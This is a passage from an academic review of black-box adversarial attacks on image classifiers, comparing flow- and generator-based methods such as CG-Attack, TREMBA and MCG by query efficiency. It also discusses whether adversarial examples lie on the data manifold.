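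and outside the budget the probability is zero. $L$ is the margin loss averaged over the surrogates, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. A model of this form is called energy-based. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favours low losses. With $\lambda=20$, the value for CIFAR-10, a perturbation whose loss is higher by 0.1 is only $e^{-2}\approx 0.14$ times as probable. With $\lambda=50$, the value for ImageNet, the factor is 0.007.

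Training then makes the flow's distribution $p$ resemble $p_E$ by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p_E}\left[\log\frac{p_E(\delta\mid x)}{p(\delta\mid x)}\right].$$

This divergence is large when the flow gives a low probability to perturbations that work well on the surrogates, so minimising it trains the flow to cover many different successful perturbations.

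The average runs over $p_E$, which is hard to sample from. Training therefore draws perturbations from the flow, 32 at a time, and gives each the weight $e^{-\lambda L}/p(\delta\mid x)$. A perturbation gets a large weight if it has a low loss on the surrogates and the flow rarely produces it. The update uses the surrogates' gradients to move each perturbation toward a lower loss, and also moves it away from regions where the flow already puts many samples. The unknown $Z(x)$ only rescales each image's gradient, so Feng and colleagues leave it out. With thousands of dimensions and 32 draws, a few large weights probably dominate each update, so the fit is likely to be rough.

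Feng and colleagues tested whether the formula describes real successful perturbations. For each of four CIFAR-10 images, they collected 100,000 such perturbations by random sampling and estimated their density by placing a small bump of probability on each. In pairs of perturbations, the one with the higher estimated density had the lower loss more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because 100,000 points are very sparse in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

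They used the same kind of density estimate to compare the flow with a Gaussian. For each test image, they measured the KL divergence from the estimate to the flow and to a Gaussian tuned by an NES attack. As a baseline, they measured the divergence between two estimates made from separate samples. The flow's divergences were much closer to the baseline, at a distance of 158 against 1,020 for the Gaussian. However, the comparison favours the flow, because an NES attack adjusts a Gaussian to lower the loss rather than to fit all successful perturbations. It also doesn't measure how many queries an attack needs.

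### Relearning the Gaussian for each image

During the attack, CG-Attack keeps the $\phi$ learned from the surrogates and relearns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each image from the target's scores. Feng and colleagues call this partial transfer. TREMBA also freezes its decoder, but CG-Attack adjusts the widths as well as the centre, and its decoder is invertible, so every perturbation in the flow's space has a code. Freezing $\phi$ can therefore make a perturbation improbable but not unreachable, whereas freezing TREMBA's decoder can rule perturbations out entirely.

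A flow's code is as long as its output. For ImageNet, CG-Attack shortens both with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps the coarsest eighth of the patterns in each direction, which leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers for a 224 by 224 image. The inverse transform turns these numbers into a smooth, full-size perturbation. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, CG-Attack uses all 3,072 numbers. The codes for both datasets are longer than TREMBA's.

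This reduction accounts for much of CG-Attack's performance on ImageNet. With the full set of wave patterns, it fooled ResNet-18 on 73.2% of images and took 973 queries on average. Keeping an eighth of them in each direction raised success to 97.3% and cut the average to 210. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, keeping half the patterns in each direction lowered success on the ResNet from 100% to 84.2% and raised the average from 82 queries to 288. Feng and colleagues suggest that these small images have little redundant detail to discard.

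To relearn $\mu$ and $\sigma$, CG-Attack uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 20 codes from the current Gaussian, decode them and submit the resulting images. Stop if one succeeds.
2. Rank the codes by loss.
3. Move $\mu$ to a weighted average of the best 10.
4. Widen the Gaussian if recent moves of $\mu$ point the same way, and narrow it if they cancel out.

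In the two-number example used for TREMBA, the codes (1.5, 0) and (1, −0.5) had the lowest losses. Averaging them equally would move the centre from (1, 0) to (1.25, −0.25). Unlike NES, CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the codes, not how much their losses differ. Full CMA-ES also learns which entries should vary together, but CG-Attack omits this to reduce the number of parameters.

The choice of search method matters little. When Feng and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with NES on CIFAR-10, the average number of queries on the four targets ranged from 58 to 85, compared with 30 to 82 for CMA-ES. The median was one query with both methods.

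### Do different classifiers share a mapping?

Partial transfer relies on the explicit assumption that flows trained on different classifiers have similar $\phi$, so that the classifiers differ mainly in $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Feng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by drawing one perturbation per image from a flow trained on three networks and submitting it to a fourth. The perturbations succeeded on 74.9% of images when the fourth network was a ResNet, 84.1% for a DenseNet, 84.5% for a VGG network and 92.1% for a PyramidNet.

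They also trained a separate flow on each target and compared its distribution with that of the flow trained on the other three networks. The KL divergence, summed over both directions, was between 48 and 91. For comparison, they added random noise to the flows' parameters, up to 1% of the largest value in each layer, and the divergence rose to between 225 and 387.

Neither test compares the parameters themselves. If 1% noise changes the distribution more than switching classifiers does, either the separately trained flows have almost identical parameters or, more plausibly, different parameters compute similar mappings. Similar mappings are enough for the attack. More importantly, all these networks had the same training images and classes, so the tests don't cover the open-set case, where the assumption is most likely to fail.

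An ablation supports partial transfer more directly. It varies which parameters the attack relearns from the target, with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| What the attack relearns | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9–92.1% | 1 |
| $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 99.9–100% | 30–82 |
| $\mu$, $\sigma$ and one layer of the flow | 97.2–99.5% | 108–134 |
| Everything | 82.4–87.5% | 386–528 |

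Relearning more of the flow makes the attack worse, presumably because a few hundred scores can't determine so many parameters.

### Results when surrogates and target match

Feng and colleagues attacked four networks on each dataset, each time using the other three as surrogates. The budget was 0.03125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The ImageNet tests used ten randomly chosen classes, and the flow trained on images from those classes. The table gives the range of success rates and mean queries over the four targets. The means include only successful attacks, so they can't be compared directly with those of Huang and Zhang.

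| Test | CG-Attack | TREMBA | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 99.9–100%, 30–82 | 90.9–97.9%, 82–126 | 93.3–100%, 135–244 |
| CIFAR-10, "airplane" | 98.8–100%, 651–861 | 91.2–98.1%, 1,082–1,332 | 99.7–100%, 827–1,432 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 97.3–100%, 77–210 | 96.7–100%, 196–332 | 100%, 219–316 |
| ImageNet, "tow truck" | 90.9–93.2%, 3,532–4,293 | 72.1–93.4%, 3,129–5,133 | 93.1–94.0%, 3,951–4,460 |
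| ImageNet, "saxophone" | 90.5–92.5%, 3,672–4,491 | 81.7–89.2%, 3,943–5,960 | 91.9–94.3%, 3,830–4,539 |

In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the median number of queries was one for every target model, so most of the reduction in queries must come from the first perturbation. If the first query succeeded as often here as in the single-perturbation test, the quarter of images on which it failed against the ResNet took about 320 queries each. The same calculation gives about 370 for the PyramidNet. CG-Attack is therefore close to a pure transfer attack on most images, with a fairly slow search for the rest.

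Targeted attacks on ImageNet are consistent with this, because a first guess rarely produces the chosen class. In these attacks, CG-Attack needed only 1% to 14% fewer queries than SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, and it succeeded less often in seven of the eight comparisons. Its advantage also depends on the target class. With "truck" as the target on CIFAR-10, SignHunter needed 610 queries against the ResNet, while CG-Attack needed 937.

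TREMBA did far worse in these targeted ImageNet tests than in Huang and Zhang's experiments, where it took 224 to 443 queries at the same budget. Feng and colleagues used three surrogates instead of four. Their target classes may also be harder, since tow trucks and saxophones lack the scales and feathers of Huang and Zhang's targets. Whatever the reason, the tests don't show that CG-Attack beats TREMBA at its best.

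When CG-Attack targets a defended classifier, it matters less than one might expect whether the surrogates are defended too. It fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 58.5% of images with undefended surrogates and 64.3% with a defended one. On a defended ImageNet network, the rates were 63.3% and 72.1%. TREMBA, with defended surrogates, reached 56.2% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on ImageNet, while SignHunter, which uses no surrogates, reached 58.1% and 60.1%. CG-Attack's flow therefore remains useful when the attacker doesn't know how the target is defended, although it then succeeds only slightly more often than SignHunter.

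### Results when they differ

Feng and colleagues created two open-set tests by splitting the training data. In one, the surrogate and target models learn the same classes from different images. In the other, they learn different classes, such as five of CIFAR-10's ten classes each. The flow takes an image as input and needs no label, so the attacker can run it on an image from a class the surrogates never learned. All these tests are untargeted. A targeted attack would need the surrogates' score for the target class during training, and surrogates that never learned the class can't provide that score.

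The figures below are mean queries, averaged over the four CIFAR-10 targets.

| Surrogates and target | CG-Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|
| Same images and classes | 53 | 189 |
| Different images, same classes | 100 | 162 |
| Different images and classes | 121 | 149 |

CG-Attack's success rate barely fell, staying above 98%, and Feng and colleagues conclude that differences in training data do not significantly degrade the attack. However, its cost more than doubled, and its advantage over SignHunter shrank from a factor of 3.6 to 1.2. (SignHunter's own figures change only because the targets are different networks, trained on less data.)

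On ten ImageNet classes, CG-Attack took 149 to 172 queries with different images and 165 to 246 with different classes as well, again with success rates above 94%. The comparisons in the second of these tests need caution. All twelve ImageNet figures for TREMBA, and all twelve for MetaAttack, another attack that learns from surrogates, match their CIFAR-10 figures to the last decimal, so at least one set must be a copying error.

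*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reran CG-Attack with one surrogate model instead of three and got much weaker results. Three of CG-Attack's designers worked on this later study. The table shows its untargeted results, again as ranges over four target models.

| Test | CG-Attack | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100%, 94–386 | 100%, 128–238 | 100%, 166–342 |
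| ImageNet | 89.6–96.5%, 178–323 | 99.4–100%, 60–178 | 99.4–100%, 73–211 |
| ImageNet, different classes | 36.3–64.4%, 476–616 | 98.5–100%, 130–392 | 100%, 207–633 |

With a single surrogate, CG-Attack lost its lead on most targets to two attacks that use no surrogate. When the surrogate and target were trained on different ImageNet classes, it failed on a third to two-thirds of the images. An attack designed to withstand surrogate biases should not depend this heavily on having several surrogates. CG-Attack still succeeded on at least 98% of images, with a median of one query, when the surrogate was trained on CIFAR-10 and the target on CIFAR-100, so the problem may be specific to larger images or to a surrogate trained on only five classes.

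The two studies also report different results for SignHunter, which doesn't use surrogates. It needed 278 queries on ResNet-18 in the tests by Feng and colleagues and 60 in those by Yin and colleagues, with the same budget. Both studies took images from ten random ImageNet classes, but different images alone seem unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold gap. If the lower figure is more accurate, CG-Attack's original lead on ImageNet came partly from a weak result for SignHunter, its strongest competitor.

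Yin and colleagues also found that compressing each input with JPEG before classification cut CG-Attack's success on one ImageNet network from 89.6% to 39.0%, while SignHunter and Square Attack still succeeded on every image. The drop is odd because JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, and CG-Attack's perturbations on ImageNet are smooth.

### MCG and later criticism

CG-Attack starts over on each image, so the attacker learns nothing about the target from earlier attacks. Yin and colleagues designed MCG (meta conditional generator) to use information from those attacks. MCG uses the same kind of flow but trains it to adapt quickly to a new image.

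Training takes place on one surrogate. The flow first learns to reproduce perturbations from projected gradient descent, the approach that Feng and colleagues had avoided. Then comes meta-learning, which treats the attack on each image as a separate task. For each of 16 images, MCG copies the flow and takes four gradient steps to make the copy fool the surrogate on that image. If $\varphi$ stands for all the shared parameters and $\varphi_i$ for those of the copy adapted to image $i$, the update is

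$$\varphi\leftarrow\varphi+\beta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\varphi_i-\varphi),$$

where $n=16$ and $\beta$ is a step size. The shared flow moves toward the average of the adapted copies. After many such updates, a few steps are enough to adapt it to an image it has not seen.

When attacking the target, MCG adjusts the last three layers of the surrogate so that its scores match those the target returned in earlier attacks. It then adapts the flow to the new image with a few gradient steps on the updated surrogate, without querying the target. Finally, it passes the result to an existing black-box attack as a starting point.

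MCG worked best with Square Attack, which searches in pixel space. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the combination took 25 to 124 queries, compared with 73 to 211 for Square Attack alone and 69 to 271 for MCG with CG-Attack. The gap between the two combinations was wider in targeted attacks, at 784 to 1,455 queries with Square Attack and 2,272 to 2,960 with CG-Attack. Once the flow had supplied a good first perturbation, continuing the search in pixel space took fewer queries than continuing in the flow's latent space.

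In an ablation on ResNet-18, a flow that had only learned to reproduce existing perturbations succeeded on the first query for 35.2% of images. Meta-training and adaptation to each image raised this to 57.9%, and updating the surrogate with the target's earlier scores added only 2.2 percentage points. Learning from past attacks, MCG's original motivation, therefore improved the first perturbation much less than training on the surrogate did.

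The flow can also be replaced. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used an ordinary convolutional generator instead, and MCG with Square Attack took 39 to 121 queries. It took 30 to 58 with the flow, while Square Attack alone took 166 to 342. The flow did better on every target, but the convolutional generator still achieved most of the reduction in queries.

In a 2026 revision of *DifAttack++*, Liu and colleagues write that the flow requires shrinking ImageNet images from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64, and that the lost detail inevitably weakens the attack. CG-Attack's supplement gives a stronger reduction, to 28 by 28, and reports better results at that size than at larger ones. On ResNet-18, the attack took 373 queries at 56 by 56 and 210 at 28 by 28. Less detail therefore helped this flow, although a flow that could handle full-size images well might do better still. Liu and colleagues could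 not test this because the code for CG-Attack's ImageNet experiments was unavailable, so they relied on its published figures.

Their other objection is that a space learned from perturbations remains tied to the dataset those perturbations came from. The failures in Yin and colleagues' open-set ImageNet test are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues respond with a network that also has to reconstruct images. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by using no surrogate and searching the latent space of a pretrained diffusion model.

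## What the data manifold is, and whether adversarial examples leave it

Many researchers think that natural images occupy a set with few dimensions, called the data manifold. This set is different from the small space of perturbations that TREMBA or CG-Attack searches, so an attack with a small latent space does not necessarily produce natural images.

The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved set inside the space of all pixel arrays. Almost every possible array looks like static, and a meaningful image stays meaningful under only a few kinds of change, such as moving or rotating the object in it (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Less is More*). *GradID* (2025) compares the set to a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. Two coordinates are enough to locate a point on the sheet, even though the room has three dimensions, so the sheet has an intrinsic dimension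 of two. For natural images of a single class, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 20 in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

Nobody can write down the true manifold of photographs, so researchers use the outputs of a generative model as a substitute. If a decoder $G$ turns a code $z$ of $k$ numbers into an image, the substitute is the set

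$$\mathcal M_G=\{G(z): z\in\mathbb R^k\}.$$

For an image $x=G(z)$, a small change $\zeta$ to the code $z$ changes the image by about $J\zeta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G$ at $z$. Such changes run along the manifold. Any perturbation is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it, and the second part moves the image off the manifold. If the manifold is $k$-dimensional, a random perturbation of $d$ pixel values has on average $k/d$ of its squared length along it. With $k=20$ and $d=150{,}528$, that is about 0.013%. An attack will therefore leave the manifold unless its design prevents this.

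An on-manifold adversarial example results from changing the code instead of the pixels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, look for a change $\zeta$ with $\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta$ such that the image $\tilde x=G(z+\zeta)$ satisfies

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every } y'\neq y .$$

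Here $f$ is the classifier's predicted label and $p$ is the true probability of a label given the image. The first condition requires the classifier to be wrong, and the second requires the original label to remain correct. Without the second condition, an attacker could turn a handwritten 5 into a 6 and count the classifier's answer of 6 as an error.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all natural images lie on the horizontal axis, where $x_2=0$. The true label is positive to the right of the origin and negative to the left. A classifier that predicts $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+10x_2)$ makes no mistakes on natural images, because $10x_2$ is zero for all of them. Any other weight on $x_2$ would give the same predictions on these images, so the training data cannot determine that weight.

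An attacker who starts at $(1,0)$ and stays on the axis has to travel a distance of 1 to reach the decision boundary, the line $x_1+10x_2=0$. The shortest path to the boundary leaves the axis and has length $1/\sqrt{1^2+10^2}\approx0.1$. It ends at about $(0.99,-0.10)$, almost straight down from the start, and only 1% of its squared length is along the axis, where the data lie.

This classifier has no on-manifold adversarial examples, because along the axis its prediction and the true label both change at the origin. If we shift its boundary slightly, so that it predicts $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+10x_2-0.2)$, it mislabels natural images with $x_1$ between 0 and 0.2. Moving from $(0.5,0)$ to $(0.1,0)$ then changes the prediction but not the true label, so $(0.1,0)$ is an on-manifold adversarial example. It is also an ordinary test error. Moving the boundary back would remove it but leave the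 classifier just as vulnerable to steps off the axis.

With many dimensions, even small weights are enough. If the image has 100 extra pixel values that are always zero in natural images, each with the same weight as $x_1$, lowering all 101 values by 0.0099 takes the score from 1 to 0. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites theoretical work that links vulnerability to this gap between the manifold's dimension and the image's.

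### Measuring the distance to the manifold

To measure how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues created a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked classifiers with projected gradient descent on the pixels. For each adversarial example, they then kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that gave the most similar image. The search almost always led back to the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the full length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

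They repeated the test on EMNIST, a set of real handwritten characters whose manifold is unknown. They approximated the manifold around each test image with the flat subspace spanned by the image's 50 nearest neighbours. The adversarial examples again seemed to leave the manifold at nearly a right angle.

The right angles alone are weak evidence about adversarial examples in particular, because random noise added to one of these 784-pixel images would also have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace. But Stutz and colleagues give a separate reason to expect the gradient to point off the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on all the natural images around $x$. The loss therefore hardly changes along the manifold, so the direction in which it rises fastest must point away from it.

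To create on-manifold adversarial examples for real images, they trained a separate VAE-GAN (an autoencoder combined with a GAN) for each class and attacked its ten-number code. Using one model per class was meant to preserve the true label. The attack changed stroke thickness, removed the tail of an 8 or took the collar off a pullover. On EMNIST, these examples lay closer to the nearest-neighbour subspaces than ordinary adversarial examples did and were much harder to find.

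As in the two-dimensional example, these on-manifold examples behaved like test errors. When Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on more images, test errors became rarer and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while pixel attacks on normally trained classifiers worked about as well as before. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) found a similar pattern on three image-classification tasks. The classifiers that resisted changes to the latent code tended to be those with high accuracy on clean images rather than those that resisted pixel attacks.

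### How well attacks along the manifold work

If on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors, a very accurate classifier should have few of them. Kindermans and Staats tested this in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), using artificial images of curves, where the task is to detect whether a curve crosses itself. They objected to using a separate decoder for each class because real classes can overlap. For example, some handwritten 7s look exactly like 1s. Their dataset has one latent space for both classes, and a program recomputes the true label from the curve's coordinates after every change.

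Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. A pixel attack with barely visible changes reduced this to 12.86%, but the best latent attack only reduced it to 94.8%. Latent and pixel changes have no common scale, but the latent attack doesn't seem to have been weak because its changes were too small. They tried nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the most effective was in the lower half of the range. Larger changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify. The errors the latent attack found tended to be on difficult curves close to the true boundary between the classes, which is why the paper's title calls them excusable.

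In a second experiment, Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training images, so that the classifier also learned the right labels for images slightly off the original manifold. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This suggests that the classifier had been vulnerable mainly because it had never trained on such images. Kindermans and Staats expect adding noise to work less well for larger images, because there is far more space around the manifold to cover.

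Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) had much more success with latent attacks in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They used generative models that take the class as an input, and attacked both standard classifiers and classifiers adversarially trained against pixel perturbations. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy after each attack.

| Classifier | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
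|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 38.88% | 7.23% |

The abstract claims that on-manifold attacks are stronger against both standard and adversarially trained classifiers. For standard classifiers, these figures support the claim only on CIFAR-10. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the latent attack was far stronger on all three datasets. Conversely, an ImageNet classifier trained on latent attacks kept only 0.03% accuracy under the pixel attack. Weakness to latent attacks and weakness to pixel attacks seem to be largely separate, as the two-dimensional example would suggest.

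Latent attacks worked much better here than on the curves, probably in part because the classifiers were less accurate. The standard ImageNet classifier mislabelled a quarter of clean images, so an attack could find many errors near the data. Another likely reason is that Xiao and colleagues could not recompute the true label, and their latent attacks sometimes changed an image a great deal. A person might have agreed with the classifier on some of the images counted as successes.

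They also tested smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10, limiting their length and allowing only the 500 directions in which images of the class vary most. A standard classifier's accuracy was 12% under these perturbations, compared with 22% when they used the 500 directions in which images vary least. But a flat 500-dimensional space is a poor approximation of a curved manifold of about 20 dimensions, and most points in it are smooth patterns that don't depict anything.

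### How much room there is off the manifold

Salvatore and colleagues approached the question from the classifier's side in 2026. They studied the set of all inputs that a classifier assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random noise and changed the pixels until the classifier was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio

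$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3.

The ratio was about 10 for natural images of one CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the inputs that a standard classifier confidently assigned to that class. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were about 20 and more than 130,000. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to reach the class the attacker wants. Nearly all of that set lies away from natural images.

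The ratio does not measure dimension in the strict sense. If a continuous classifier is more than 90% confident about an input, it stays that confident after any small enough change to the pixels, so the set of such inputs always has full dimension. Because the samples started as noise that already varied in every direction, the high ratio mainly shows that the classifier can become confident near almost any starting point, which is still enough for the argument. Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with a lower ratio were harder to attack, although even the most robust had ratios far above that of natural images.

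*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar difference inside CLIP, which represents each image as a vector. The vectors for adversarial images vary more in directions where those for clean images vary little. This is evidence about CLIP's internal representation, not about distances between the images themselves.

### What TREMBA and CG-Attack constrain

These findings concern attacks that change pixels freely or change the code of a whole image. TREMBA and CG-Attack do neither, so whether their images stay near the manifold depends on which perturbations they have learned.

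Training in both attacks depends only on the surrogates' scores and the perturbation budget, so it does not favour likely images. Two perturbations that fool the surrogates equally well are equally good for training, even if one leaves a plausible photograph and the other covers it with feather-like patterns. CG-Attack's flow takes the clean image as input, but uses it to predict which perturbations will succeed, not which results would look natural. Feng and colleagues describe another attack, AdvFlow, as assuming that adversarial images are distributed much like clean ones, an assumption CG-Attack does not make.

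Suppose that a TREMBA-style decoder has a code of a single number and is trained against the classifier in the example with 101 pixel values. Its best attack within a per-pixel budget is to lower all 101 values together. Its latent space then has one dimension, the same as the manifold, yet 99% of the squared length of every perturbation is in directions off the manifold. The images $x+\delta$ form a line that meets the manifold only at $x$. A low-dimensional set of perturbations is therefore not the data manifold, and searching it does not keep an attack on the manifold.

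The budget keeps $x+\delta$ close to a real photograph, and so close to the manifold, in every attack that uses the same budget, including NES. If being close counted as being on-manifold, nearly every adversarial example in this literature would be on-manifold.

Attacks that search a space of whole images use the decoder to constrain which images they can produce. For example, *SCOOTER* (2025) describes an attack that moves along a low-dimensional manifold inside a diffusion model's latent space.

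### The case for calling learned perturbations natural

One can still reasonably argue that learned perturbations are related to natural images. Huang and Zhang saw fish scales and feathers in TREMBA's perturbations, and classifiers recognised the target class in perturbations from similar generators. Scales are also one way photographs of tench differ from photographs of other things, so a perturbation made of scales should have a larger component along natural directions than random noise does. Xiao and colleagues' result with 500 directions also fits this argument, since perturbations along directions in which images vary a lot fooled the classifier more often.

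Garcia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a smaller search space brings perturbations closer to the manifold. They modified decision-based attacks to search a coarse grid and enlarge the result to image size. They estimated distance to the manifold with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's internal features on two sets of images and is zero when the statistics match. With an 8 by 8 grid on CIFAR-10, the FID between the adversarial images and the originals fell from 0.240 to 0.028 for a standard classifier and from 0.244 to 0.026 for an adversarially trained one. All the adversarial images stayed within a perturbation budget of 0.031.

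However, a second measure, LPIPS, did not show the same improvement. It also uses a neural network's features, but compares each image with its own original, and lower values mean greater similarity. For the standard classifier, LPIPS rose from 0.496 to 0.624, although it varied so much between images that Garcia and colleagues consider the difference unlikely to be visible. The coarser search also succeeded on fewer images, 82.6% instead of 100% after 40,000 queries. Enlarging a grid makes perturbations smooth but adds no other information about photographs. The lower FID may therefore mean only that the network features it uses respond less to smooth patterns than to fine noise.

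An earlier version of the work, *Hard-label Manifolds* (2021), also tried the decoder of an autoencoder trained on images. This too lowered the FID, but Garcia and colleagues found that the decoder's crude approximation of the manifold could add distortion.

Adding a natural-looking perturbation to a photograph need not give a natural image, because the data manifold is curved. The point halfway between two points on a crumpled sheet of paper is usually not on the paper. A street scene covered in faint fish scales is an unlikely photograph, even though streets and fish scales both appear in real ones. So TREMBA's perturbations can carry natural, class-like structure, but that doesn't mean its adversarial images lie on the data manifold.

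### What a generator cannot guarantee

Decoding a whole image has limits too, because $\mathcal M_G$ only approximates the true manifold. It can include unnatural images. Stutz and colleagues obtained some misshapen letters, and most of their on-manifold examples for CelebA, a set of face photographs, were not very realistic. $\mathcal M_G$ can also leave out natural images that the generator never learned to produce, so the classifier may still make mistakes on those images even if a latent attack fails.

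For photographs, it isn't clear what the true manifold should include. Kindermans and Staats note that different lenses distort images differently and that compression leaves traces. A faint pattern might be off the manifold for one camera and on it for another. They still consider the idea sound, and attribute the failure of defences based on it to the difficulty of learning a good approximation of the manifold.

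The effect of the limit $\eta$ on the change to the code also depends on the generator. The same value can allow a slight change to the image with one generator and a different object with another. Xiao and colleagues chose $\eta$ by looking at the quality of the generated images, and for adversarial training they used 1 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet.

A large enough move along the manifold will change what the image shows. Class-specific generators reduce this risk only as far as they have learned the class correctly. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make adversarial images. In a plot of a classifier's internal features for these and clean images, the adversarial images form clusters between the true class and the target class. Images in that region may well fool a classifier, but some may also leave a person unsure which label is right.

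## Attacks that decode a whole image from a latent code

An attack that decodes whole images usually starts from a code for a photograph, which comes from an encoder or a separate search. The attack then runs in a loop:

1. Move the code by a small amount.
2. Decode it into a complete image, $x'=G(z)$.
3. Submit that image to the target model.
4. Use the answer to choose the next move.

TREMBA runs almost the same loop but adds the decoder's output to the photograph. In the attacks described in this section, the decoder generates the whole submitted image. This supports the claim that the image stays near the data manifold, but makes it hard to keep the image close to the photograph.

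### Reconstruction error and changes of content

Even without an attack, encoding a photograph and decoding it again changes it slightly, and this change is called the reconstruction error. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) measured it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared pixel difference in decibels and is higher for more similar images. The average PSNR was 25.98 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 0.05. Under a budget of 0.05, many pixels would therefore be over the limit before the attack began. The unattacked reconstructions also counted as successful attacks in 10.2% of cases, although the classifiers may have mislabelled some of the original photographs too.

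The error remains as the search goes on. For a photograph $x$ with code $z_0$,

$$\|G(z)-x\|\;\le\;\|G(z)-G(z_0)\|+\|G(z_0)-x\| .$$

The attacker can shrink the distance between the two decoded images by moving $z$ back toward $z_0$, but the last term, the reconstruction error, stays the same. So the image approaches the reconstruction rather than the photograph, however many queries the attacker makes.

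The other difficulty is that moving the latent code too far can turn the object into something else. The attacker can't keep every move small, because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes near a clear example of a class. The target's outputs show whether a move has changed the predicted label, but not whether a person would still give the image its original label.

### The first searches: GANs and a flow

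In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) trained a GAN on clean images, then trained a second network, the inverter, to estimate a given image's latent code. Their attack draws random codes around that estimate, widening the range until at least one decodes to an image that the target classifier labels differently, and keeps the nearest such code. It needs only the target's labels. Because the attack minimizes the change to the code, it doesn't limit the change to the pixels, and it relies on nearby codes decoding to images of the same thing.

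In *AdvFlow* (2020), Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie replaced the GAN with a normalising flow trained on clean images. Because a flow is invertible, there is no reconstruction error. AdvFlow runs NES on this code, using the target's scores, and clips every decoded image to the budget:

$$x'=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves each pixel value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the photograph back to the limit.

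A flow gives only limited protection against unnatural images, because its code is as long as the image and every possible array of pixels, including pure static, is the output of some code. The flow can only make natural images more probable, and AdvFlow benefits from this by sampling close to the code of a real photograph. Clipping can then push the image away from what the flow decoded. AdvFlow also has to search as many dimensions as the image has, so any saving in queries has to come from how the flow arranges its codes.

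*Unrestricted Black-Box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) again uses a GAN and relies on the target's labels. Its attack, Latent-HSJA, applies HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a decision-based attack on pixels, to the codes of StyleGAN2, a GAN that can produce detailed faces. Suppose the attacker wants a face-recognition model to mistake person A for person B. The attack starts from the code of B's picture, which already gets the desired label, and moves toward the code of A's picture until the label is about to change. There it tries small random changes to the code. It adds up the changes that keep the desired label and subtracts those that lose it, which gives a direction into the region where the label holds. After a step in that direction, it can move toward A's code again. The image fools the target at every stage and becomes more like A's picture with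 further queries.

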